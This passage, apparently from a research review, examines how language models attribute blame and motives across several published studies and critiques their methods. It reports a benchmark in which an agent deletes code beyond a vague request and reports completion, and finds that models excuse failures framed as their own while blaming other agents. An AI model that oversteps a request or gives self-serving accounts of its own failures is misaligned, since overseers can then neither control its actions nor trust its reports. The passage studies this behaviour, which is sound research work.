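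The measure doesn't separate effort from ability, a distinction that matters a good deal for blame. If the model swapped the first two figures, giving 20% to low effort and 50% to low ability, d would still be 0.4. But "She didn't practise" is a reproach and "She finds maths hard" mostly isn't, because she could have controlled only whether she practised. Raj and colleagues acknowledge pooling effort and ability.

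Aya, the smallest of the three main models, mostly attributed both successes and failures to difficulty and luck. Qwen and Llama cited effort most and task difficulty least. Different companies made these models, so size may not explain the difference. The researchers therefore compared three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found the same shift, from external explanations in the small models to internal ones in the largest.

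That check also contradicts one of the paper's main findings, that models tend to treat people generously, explaining success by internal causes and failure by external ones. In the comparison of Llama models, the largest leaned more towards effort and ability when explaining failures and more towards outside causes when explaining successes. If larger models are the better guide to later systems, the less generous pattern is the one to worry about, though this evidence comes from a single family of models.

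With one person in the prompt, the largest differences were between men and women. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men received mostly external ones. The models often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. Some of these results may fit Raj and colleagues' conclusion that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but the harsh judgements of French and German failures and the similar treatment of White and Black men do not.

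Showing that a model treats groups unequally requires comparing the groups with one another. The significance tests in the single-person experiments instead compare each group's d with zero. For Llama-3.3-70B, 208 of 240 such tests on race remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, which shows that the model nearly always leaned one way or the other. A model that treated every group identically but usually cited effort would also produce significant results.

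Raj and colleagues then added a second person with the same outcome, so that both won or both failed, and subtracted the first person's new d from her old one. A negative difference means that the model explains her outcome more by her own qualities when the second person is present. For example, if her d rises from 0.40 alone to 0.55 with the second person, the difference is −0.15.

All three models blamed people more for failing when someone else had failed too. This is a little surprising because, by Kelley's consensus cue, a second failure suggests that the task is hard and should reduce blame for the first. But two failures are weak evidence of consensus, and the comparison may have drawn attention to the individuals.

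Aya and Llama gave people more internal credit for a success when a second person had also succeeded, while Qwen gave them less. The paper's summary is that models reduce credit for success and increase blame for failure when two identities appear together. That is accurate for Qwen, but the part about success is wrong for Aya and Llama.

The second person's identity also made some difference. Qwen tended to attribute East Asian people's successes to external causes, whoever they appeared with. On religion, Aya tended to favour Christians and Jews when explaining failures, while Qwen and Llama favoured Sikhs and Buddhists when explaining successes. Prompts that included African, Greek or German people tended to produce external explanations of success and internal explanations of failure. In some comparisons, the models attributed White people's failures to internal causes more than they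 did other people's failures, which the researchers note runs against real-world power relations. A single prejudice would be difficult to identify from these results, so a company using one of these models would need to test it on the kind of case the company handles.

In the last set of prompts, the second person was an observer who offered an opinion, such as that the winner had been lucky. The researchers called this the actor-observer setting, but it has little to do with Jones and Nisbett's hypothesis because the model was a third party throughout. It tests whether the model's explanation depends on who gives the opinion. Stating the observer's identity shifted the answers, most strongly when the observer had cited difficulty or luck. The paper describes the larger models as most affected by identity in one summary and Aya as most affected in another. These statements use different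 measures, the raw change in d and a standardised difference, so both may be true, but the ranking of models evidently depends on which measure is used.

### Blaming an AI agent or its user

In *Talent or Luck?* the model always judged somebody else. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the contrast between judging oneself and judging others, this time with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for somebody. Developers often have one agent check another's work, and the check is less useful if the verdict depends on which agent gives it.

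The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark contains 200 short records of tasks that went wrong. In 100 of them a human user gives an agent a request, and in the other 100 one agent instructs another. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure open to debate. In one example, an agent asks a second agent to "clean up the code" in a file with unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines, including an old function, and reports that it has finished. The request was vague, but the second agent could have asked for clarification.

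Each model judged every record twice, once after being told that it had done the work and once after being told that it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent that did the work, and an external cause, such as an unclear request. The table gives the results as percentages of the 100 records of each type.

| Model | Human user: verdict changed with role | Human user: agent blamed in both roles | Two agents: verdict changed with role | Two agents: working agent blamed in both roles |
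|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 94 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 72 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 79 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 83 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 51 | 32 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 74 | 29 | 28 |

Li and colleagues report that changing the role triggers the asymmetry in over 20% of cases for most models. The verdict changes at all in over 20% of cases for all six models when both parties are agents, but for only three when one is human.

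Some verdicts would change anyway, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. In the two-agent records, 154 of the 187 changed verdicts across the six models went the way Jones and Nisbett would have predicted, with the model blaming outside causes when the work was supposedly its own and blaming the agent when the work was someone else's. In the records with a human user, 104 of the 116 changed verdicts went the same way. GPT-5.1 blamed the working agent in 45 of the two-agent records when it was supposedly that agent, and in 65 when it was supposedly the reviewer. This effect of the prompt is much clearer than any in the 2024 evaluation.

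The researchers suggest that the effect is worst in small models and weaker in more capable ones. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 changed its verdict more often than the smaller GPT-5-mini on both kinds of record. DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion parameters) changed its verdict more often than Qwen3-4B (four billion) on the two-agent records.

In records with a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the AI agent in both roles 94% of the time and never blamed outside causes in both. This left little room for its verdict to change, so its figure of 6% for these records does not show impartiality. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to side with the user and say it needs further investigation.

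The records may be part of the explanation. For those with a human user, the researchers told GPT-5.1 to have the user leave out a requirement "that seems obvious to a human" and to have the agent press on confidently. A reader could fairly say that the agent should have noticed the omission. The two-agent records are different cases, so the drop from 94% to 42% can't be attributed to the absence of a human alone. A better comparison would use the same record twice and change only whether the request came from a person or an agent. GPT-5.1 also wrote the cases it judged, so its result is the least suitable of the six to generalise from.

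The human in these records had given a vague instruction, and the models mostly excused the human and faulted the machine. This result runs opposite to the usual worry about dispositional bias, that language models blame people by default. But a vague instruction is hardly misconduct, so the result does not show that GPT-5.1 would excuse a person who had falsified a safety log.

### What a chosen answer can show

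A model can only pick from the options the experimenter offers. In an example from Raj and colleagues, Mary did not receive an award in a maths competition because she never entered it, but none of the four options covers that explanation. The options also leave out people's reasons for acting, so a model given options like these could not answer that the warehouse worker needed the rent money.

Another problem with the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark is that the model must assign the fault to one side, although GPT-5.1 wrote the records so that both sides had plausibly contributed. If a model puts the agent's share of the fault at 49% in one role and 51% in the other, its verdict reverses although its assessment has hardly changed. The benchmark would count this the same as a shift from 10% to 90%. Asking for a percentage would show how large the asymmetry is as well as how often it changes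 the verdict.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. Raj and colleagues compared two ways of stating a person's nationality, roughly "Anna, a German" and "Anna, who is German". Llama-3.3-70B gave the same explanation for both wordings 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the nationality and the subject. They consider this stable, which it is for many purposes, but agreement ranged from 80% to 93% for people described as African and from 91% to 98% for Americans. Some of the apparent difference in how the model treats two groups could come from less consistent answers about one of them.

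The order of the options also matters. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The sample prompts in *Talent or Luck?* put effort and ability first. If all the prompts did so, a model that favoured early options would appear to prefer internal causes. This could distort the finding that larger models prefer internal causes, but it would not explain differences between groups, since the list would be the same for every group.

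Some of the templates also state the cause. In one, a woman misses a promotion "due to underperformance", and in another she cannot present her research because of technical problems. Choosing an internal cause for the first and an external one for the second requires only reading comprehension. Comparisons between groups are again unaffected, because the wording is the same for everyone, but the overall level of d depends partly on how many templates of each kind the researchers happened to include.

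The "actor" in these experiments has not done anything. A person explaining their own false entry remembers the threat and what they were thinking, while an observer has to guess. The model reads the same text in both roles and has no memory of acting, so any difference in its answers must come from the wording of the role, perhaps because people write differently about themselves and others in the text it learned from. The role can also include a job, as in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, where the observer is a reviewer and is therefore expected to look for faults in an agent's work. An experimenter could separate the effect of the job from the effect of judging oneself or another by having a model attempt a task and fail, then showing it the record as its own work or another agent's, with the same instruction to review it.

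Very few of the cases involve wrongdoing. The 2024 evaluation used controversial acts, which need not be wrong, and the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark used misunderstandings. The 200 failures in *Talent or Luck?* include poor exam results, missed goals and unpopular podcasts. The closest to misconduct are probably an athlete's penalty for unsportsmanlike behaviour and a health worker who overlooks an allergy to a medicine. A model might well attribute a failed exam to low effort and still take a threat into account when judging a false safety record. Unlike failures, which people usually want to avoid, deliberate violations are committed for a reason, and none of these tests covers that reason.

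The most serious limitation is that the tests have no known right answers, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge in their prompts. Nobody can say whether an imaginary woman failed her chemistry exam because she didn't study, and a model that selects low effort may be right about most people who fail chemistry. Unequal treatment is easier to criticise, because a change of name or religion should rarely alter the explanation of an otherwise identical failure, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations was mistaken.

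Later in the same paper, Li and colleagues used failures with known causes when they trained a model to resist the effect of roles. In these tasks, a search step finds documents or tables and a model then works out an answer from them. A failure is external if the search missed something necessary, and internal if the model had everything it needed and still got the answer wrong. Without special training, QwQ-32B correctly classified cases as external failures, internal failures or correct answers 53% of the time on financial questions and 34% on database questions. Its errors here are mistakes about causes, unlike a preference for effort over luck.

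## Model predictions checked against what people did

Researchers can count how many people obey, cheat or change their minds when an experiment changes their situation, so they can check a model's prediction against the result. They can't do this with a model's explanation of why an imaginary woman failed her chemistry exam. They also don't have to sort explanations into character and circumstance, because the model only has to give a number.

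A judge who gives character too much weight should expect people to behave much the same in any situation, and so underestimate the effect of changing it. In the earlier figures for 1,000 warehouse workers, 105 falsified the log without the threat and 540 did so with it. A judge who predicted a rise from 105 to 200 would make the same kind of mistake as Bierbrauer's observers. A cynic who predicted a rise from 400 to 835 would think too badly of the workers but would get the effect of the threat exactly right, since both rises are 435.

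### Forecasts of experiments

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people read different messages or stories and then answer questions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans for *AI Forecasting*. They had GPT-4 answer as various Americans would and compared its answers between conditions. The differences correlated at 0.85 with those the original researchers had found. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't fully explain it.

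A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but not that it got their size right. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, predicting effects about twice as big as the real ones, according to the economist Bickley's account of the *Nature* paper.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 published psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 and found the same tendency. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but their Fisher's z values were two to three times the human ones. Fisher's z is a rescaled correlation, ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]. A human correlation of 0.20 would become about 0.38 if z doubled and 0.54 if it tripled.

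A simple dispositional bias would make a model's predicted effects too small, so these results count against it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a standardised effect depends on how much answers vary as well as how far the average moves. Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by one point for both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 2 for people and 1 for the model, the standardised effects are 0.5 and 1.0. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that cleaner data could explain some of their results. This is less likely to explain the doubling that Bickley describes, because a narrow spread does not by itself enlarge a difference between averages.

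The models may also have responded to details that people overlook. A volunteer might skim a story and miss the sentence the experimenter changed, but a model processes every word. When the original study found no effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. Some of those effects may be real ones that a small human study missed, but producing an effect almost everywhere is weak evidence that a model understands situations.

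The models did worse on interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, and reproduced only 46% to 63% of them. This matters for misconduct because the same pressure can affect people differently. In the warehouse figures, the threat raises false entries by 45 percentage points among honest workers and by 30 among dishonest ones. A judge who misses that difference will draw the wrong conclusion about a person from a signature. Replication rates were also lower for studies of race, gender and ethics.

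People's survey answers after reading a message may not match what they do when facing a threat. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, came closer to real behaviour by using experiments conducted outside the laboratory. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time across 319 of these studies, but did worse on those about gender or non-Western settings. This score mostly measures whether a model predicts the direction of a change in behaviour, so it would not show whether the model consistently underestimated the size of that change.

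### Milgram's experiment, simulated

In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had language models write records of imaginary volunteers taking part in well-known experiments, including Milgram's obedience study. A 2025 review, *Recalibrating the Compass*, lists the obedience study among the four whose effects the simulations reproduced. The models they used are now several generations old.

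As with the Castro essays, the models had very probably read about Milgram's result, and anyone who has can predict that about 65% of the volunteers will give the highest shock. Milgram's Yale students made their predictions without knowing the result, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that even the most pessimistic of them expected only 3% to go that far. A model that predicts better than the students did may simply have remembered the answer, so its accuracy is little evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar kind of pressure.

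Milgram's variations would make a harder test than his headline figure. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) gives approximate rates of full obedience: 40% with the victim in the same room, 20% when the experimenter left, 10% when two other participants refused, and almost zero when two experimenters disagreed. A judge who thought the volunteers were simply cruel would expect little change when the experimenter left. But these figures are in textbooks too, so a convincing test would use unpublished experiments on obedience, cheating or helping, and ask the model for a rate at each of several levels of pressure.

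### Assuming that people are rational

Models can also overestimate how well people make decisions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They had real people's choices for 9,831 such problems. Their standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. By that standard, both options in this example are worth $5.

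When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value choice, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with what people chose. The correlation with expected value was higher for more capable models, rising from 0.57 for Llama-3-8B to 0.80 for Llama-3-70B. When GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

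People may share this error. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were, but did not ask anyone to predict other people's choices in the same gambles. They did compare GPT-4o with people on a second task, which was to judge how strongly each of 47 choices between groups of sweets suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, and both closely followed a model of a rational chooser.

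Such inferences go wrong when the behaviour was a mistake. Suppose that, without any threat, 60 of the 100 dishonest workers make false entries on purpose, and 45 of the 900 honest workers make them by filling in the wrong line. As before, a worker with a false entry is then 57% likely to be dishonest. An observer who puts the honest workers' error rate at 0.5% instead of 5% expects only 4.5 honest mistakes. The observer therefore puts the probability of dishonesty at 60/64.5, or 93%, and takes an honest mistake as a sign of a preference for cheating.

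Constrained choices are more complicated, because a rational observer who knows about the threat should allow for it. The worker had to choose between a false entry and his job, so signing shows that he valued the job more than an accurate log, not that he likes falsifying records. The inference goes wrong if the observer leaves out the threat or assumes the worker calmly considered every alternative. For example, he could have hung a warning tag on the forklift later. If he was too frightened to think of that, an observer who assumes he did will conclude that he didn't care who got hurt.

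Liu and colleagues also ran the second task with electric shocks in place of sweets, which is closer to the worker's position because every option is unpleasant. Accepting one shock to avoid two others doesn't show that someone likes it. GPT-4o's correlation with human rankings fell to 0.87, and its correlation with the best-fitting rational model fell from 0.95 to 0.74. The correlation between people's rankings and the rational model fell less, from 0.98 to 0.93. This is only one abstract task, but it suggests that the models of 2024 were less reliable at inferring preferences when every option was unpleasant.

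Over-rational predictions and exaggerated situational effects may even have a common cause. A standard formula for choice, which Liu and colleagues use in a simpler form, gives the probability of choosing the first of two options as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βD))

where D is how much more the person values the first option, and β is how reliably people choose what they value. Suppose a bonus raises D from −0.5 to 0.5. If β is 1, the share of people choosing the first option rises from 38% to 62%. If β is 4, it rises from 12% to 88%. An observer who overestimates β therefore expects the bonus to change behaviour too much, and also treats each choice as stronger evidence of what the chooser wanted. The experiments on gambles and on published studies used different tasks, so this explanation is only a possibility. But it means that a model could overestimate the power of situations and still read too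 much into one person's act.

### Simulated personalities

If a model overestimates how much character influences behavior, the people it plays should follow their assigned traits more closely than real people follow theirs. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* with a dispute between the buyer and the seller of a sports jersey over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. They compared 248 role-played conversations between people with simulated ones in which GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash played both sides. The people had taken a questionnaire on five broad personality traits, while the models received traits as lists of adjectives.

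None of the five traits reliably predicted how good a settlement a person got, but with all three models, more agreeable characters got worse settlements. A dispositional bias would produce this pattern, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers used an estimate from the human data to set how much each simulated character cared about the apology, based partly on its agreeableness. This may have created some of the link between agreeableness and worse settlements. Trait effects are also harder to detect in people because a questionnaire measures traits with error, while a prompt specifies them exactly.

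Other measures didn't show the same pattern. Neuroticism predicted whether people accepted an offer, but no trait predicted acceptance by GPT-4o mini or Gemini. Claude and Gemini resembled people in that personality showed no effect on whether they answered one competitive move with another, such as a threat with a threat.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models that were assigned traits described themselves accordingly in questionnaires, but their behaviour in tests of risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not change consistently. This is closer to the opposite of over-consistency, though these models were playing a character, which is different from judging one. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites work in which models often failed to notice when characters acted against their stated traits. A model with that weakness could read that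 an honest worker had falsified a log and not see that this was unusual and needed explaining.

### From averages to one person

The exaggerated effects are the stronger evidence because they come from two large collections of experiments. They make it hard to argue that these models predicted as if situations barely mattered, at least in surveys and written scenarios. The evidence for over-consistent characters is limited and mixed. The rationality finding is well supported for gambles but relates only indirectly to character. Neither pattern shows how a model would explain a particular person's actions.

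Predicting individuals is much harder than predicting averages. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality, and had it answer new questions as that person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their simulated twins averaged only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 out of 1 for the average closeness of their answers to the real ones, while a model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, scored 0.746. The researchers suspect that the twins relied mostly on demographic stereotypes. If so, a detailed file on the warehouse worker might add little to what a model already predicts for men of his age and income.

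Even a perfect forecast of the average would not show why he signed. The table compares two beliefs about the same 1,000 workers, one based on the earlier figures and the other on the assumption that half of them are dishonest.

| | 100 dishonest workers | 500 dishonest workers |
|---|---|---|
| False entries without the threat | 60 dishonest + 45 honest = 105 | 100 dishonest + 5 honest = 105 |
| False entries under the threat | 90 dishonest + 450 honest = 540 | 450 dishonest + 90 honest = 540 |
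| Probability that a worker who signs under threat is dishonest | 17% | 83% |

Both beliefs predict the effect of the threat exactly, so they would score the same on a prediction test. But a judge who held the first would think the man was probably honest, while a judge who held the second would think he probably wasn't. To tell which judge is right, researchers would need separate evidence of how many workers are dishonest, such as how workers behave when they face no threat and think nobody will check.

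Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it each need their own evidence. If a model predicts that 540 workers will sign and adds that a particular worker signed out of fear, counting the signatures can confirm the prediction but not the motive. Wu and Dreher (2026) found in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* that a model's judgment of a whistleblowing doctor's character can match people's judgments even when the motives it attributes to the doctor differ from the ones people do.

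## Cases judged by both people and models

When people and models read the same case and answer the same questions, researchers can see who judges more charitably and where the judgements diverge. The human answers are only a comparison, because most of these cases are fictional and people may themselves give too little weight to circumstances.

### A doctor who learns of fraud

In Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing study, Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for more treatment than patients received. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Other researchers had already put this case to two groups, of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Dreher gave it to five models, which answered as imaginary Germans of roughly the same ages and sexes as the human groups.

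Respondents rated 12 statements about what Bauer wanted, three for each of four motives, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The deontic scale covers duty, such as wanting to do the right thing, the prosocial scale covers wanting to help others, and the individualistic scale covers wanting an advantage for oneself. The competitive scale covers hostility, meaning a wish to harm people, humiliate them or make them look bad. All the statements were about Bauer's reasons, so nobody had to sort explanations into character and circumstance. Respondents also rated Bauer on 16 traits, including honesty and loyalty, which together gave a score for moral character.

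The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud by any route instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Who judged | Helping others | Hostility | Self-interest | Duty | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | −0.80 | +2.55 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | −0.73 | +3.62 | +2.27 |
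| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | −2.76 | +4.95 | +2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.93 | +2.61 |

People and models all rated Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. People attributed more hostility to Bauer for reporting, but no greater wish to help. Every model attributed a greater wish to help, and three of the five attributed less hostility. Averaged over all the versions, the models rated helpfulness 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, but self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower.

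The models look generally charitable in these averages, which combine judgments of a doctor who exposed fraud by going to a newspaper with judgments of one who stayed silent and let it continue. The next table shows the two doctors separately.

| Who judged | Silent: character | Silent: self-interest | Newspaper: character | Newspaper: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.70 | 3.80 | 3.38 | 3.68 |
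| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.46 | 3.05 | 4.36 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 2.53 | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.95 | 4.78 | 3.71 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.09 | 2.14 | 4.08 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.19 | 4.64 | 4.55 | 1.67 |

When Bauer, the doctor, kept quiet, Gemini and gpt-oss judged the doctor more harshly than people did and attributed nearly a point more self-interest to the doctor. Keeping quiet is the only thing Bauer does in this study that most people would call wrong, so these two models judged misconduct less charitably than people did. DeepSeek and Llama were more lenient than people even in this case.

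People and models differed most over the decision to go to a newspaper. People rated Bauer's hostility 1.70 points higher for going to the press than for going to the compliance department. Across the models, the increase ranged from 0.23 to 1.32 points. In the larger human group, the doctor who went to the press scored only 0.19 points higher on character than the one who kept quiet. Choosing a newspaper when the hospital has a compliance department is some evidence of a wish to embarrass somebody, so the models may have rated Bauer's hostility too low, but this can't be checked because Bauer is fictional.

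A researcher who compared only the character scores could easily have missed all this. In the smaller group, the correlation between human and model averages for character was at least 0.90 for every model. But each correlation uses four pairs of averages, one for each thing Bauer could do. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the newspaper's informant almost identically.

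People who suspected hostility also tended to think worse of Bauer's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. The models' hostility ratings were rarely high, which left less chance for the link to appear. The study used only one story, and no respondents rated Dr Schmitt, who committed the fraud.

### Responsible, but not penalised

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, used cases in which the person judged has clearly contributed to the harm. In these cases, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

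When asked whether Patient B was responsible for the habit, people averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and the models averaged 4.43. The models that reasoned before answering also gave answers close to people's about B's responsibility for the disease and for losing the kidney. The other models assigned B less responsibility for both.

The respondents then had to decide who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest preferred to decide at random. Models usually chose to decide at random. Those that reasoned chose A 9.4% of the time, and those that didn't reason chose A 24.7% of the time. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which chose A almost every time, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose B in about a fifth of its answers. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit, models averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale and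 people averaged 3.9.

Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that had rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of it acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Reasoning led most of the models to assign more responsibility but did not make them more likely to act on it.

Developers train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, which could explain the models' preference for a lottery. The researchers think this is only part of the explanation, and one of their reasons is that the models called the alternative unfair. This reason is weak, because a model trained that way would presumably also learn to call the alternative unfair. In any case, a lottery is a defensible way to allocate a kidney, and people do not agree that habits should count.

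Researchers who asked only about responsibility would have concluded that people and models agree, while those who looked only at the kidney decision might have concluded that models don't hold patients responsible. A firm that asked a model about the warehouse worker could likewise be told that he was fully responsible and that dismissing him would be unfair. Anyone using models as simulated jurors would need to check the verdict and the sentence separately.

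### When the circumstances change

The kidney study also comes close to the fair test described earlier, because it varied what Patient B knew. In one version, B knew the habit could damage the kidneys. In another, B didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third, B didn't know and couldn't easily have found out.

People's ratings hardly changed between these versions. The models rated B similarly whether B knew the risk or could have found out, but assigned much less responsibility and fault when B had no access to the information. Nearly all 19 model configurations changed their ratings more than people did on every question. Among models that didn't reason first, the share giving the kidney to A fell from 37.4% when B knew the risk to 12.6% when B couldn't have known. The models were about as lenient when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told B that the habit was safe.

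This comparison is some of the best evidence against the idea that models neglect circumstances more than people do. Foreknowledge is one of the conditions for responsibility in Shaver's theory, and on that theory the people in the study adjusted their judgments too little for it. But ignorance is only one kind of excuse, and the study didn't vary coercion, which the social attribution benchmark of Yu and colleagues treats separately. A model that excuses an uninformed smoker might still give too little weight to a manager's threat.

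Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed other circumstances. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers in danger with the decision-maker's family. For each change they measured

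shift = P(break the rule, changed case) − P(break the rule, original case)

If a model chooses to kill the leader 20% of the time when the hostages are strangers and 32% when they are family, the shift is 0.12. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, the average shift was 0.122 for family, 0.105 for suffering and 0.083 for benefits. Most of the models' shifts were similar in size, between 0.05 and 0.15, but for most models the largest shift was for benefits.

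How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers shifted as theirs did when the dilemmas changed. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people on only 35% of the originals. Yet when the researchers described suffering, its shifts correlated with human shifts at 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, which matched people on 65% of the originals. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank models reliably, but they are enough to show that a model can agree with people on one version of a case and still respond differently to an excuse. The respondents were also choosing what to do, and a choice is easier to excuse in advance than an act that has already hurt somebody.

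### Force and effort

The whistleblowing and kidney studies make models look lenient, at least towards some people. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, found a pattern that is harsh on people who try hard and fail. They asked ten models to assign credit or blame, from 0 to 10, to two contestants who try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, which is the most force he could exert, and an effort, which is the share of that strength he uses:

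force = strength × effort

The lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box. Suppose the box weighs 6. Tom has a strength of 2 and tries as hard as he can, so his force is 2. Ben has a strength of 10 but uses 30% of it, so his force is 3. Together they exert 5, so the lift fails.

A judge who goes by force blames Tom slightly more than Ben, because Tom contributed less. A judge who goes by effort blames Ben and excuses Tom. A third approach assigns blame by who could have changed the result by trying harder. Tom was already giving full effort. Ben needed only 40% effort, and if his effort were equally likely to be any whole percentage from 31 to 100, he would have succeeded in 61 of 70 cases, or 87%. In earlier experiments, the best fit to people's judgements gave equal weight to actual effort and to what both partners could have changed by trying harder.

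Most of the models' judgements fitted the force rule better than the mixture that describes people's judgements, and the models differed from people mainly on failed lifts. For those lifts, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.71 with the force rule and 0.34 with the mixture, and Llama 3.1 405B's at 0.62 and 0.38. Oddly, Qwen2.5 7B tended to blame contestants more if they had pushed harder.

The evidence that models rely on force is weaker for successful lifts, because the rules mostly make similar predictions there. GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.82 with force and 0.79 with the human mixture. GPT-4o's judgments correlated more strongly with a rule based on what both partners could have changed (0.72) than with force (0.58). Within each family, larger models judged failures more like people did. All ten models are now old, so newer ones may match people's judgments.

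According to Weiner's account, a judge who blames Tom more than Ben is blaming Tom for a lack of strength he couldn't control. In the warehouse case, the equivalent would be blaming a man who can't read the checklist more than one who didn't bother to read it.

### Punishing an unfair split

Judges in the box task give up nothing by blaming somebody. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which punishing somebody can require giving up points. One player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with 10 points can accept the division, or give up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round, to take away everything the divider kept. The researchers ran the game with 1,159 adults and 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

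All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of o3-mini punishing were 11.7 times the human odds. If people punished 30% of the time, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time.

People also punished more as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed nearly flat up to 20:10, so they treated a player who kept one point more than his share much like one who kept twice as much as he gave. People were usually less willing to punish when they had to give up more points to do it. This affected the models less, which isn't surprising because a model has no use for the points.

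The researchers also had participants rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt before deciding. This made people punish more, and it increased punishment by GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models more than it did for people. One extra question can therefore make a model look harsher relative to people. A model may simply choose the action that fits a strongly negative rating it has just given, so the increase doesn't show that the models were angry.

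The player who divides the points in this game has no excuse, since nobody has threatened him and the observer knows nothing about his needs. The results therefore show how severely models punish an unexplained act, but not whether they would discount an explanation.

### When the accused tells the story

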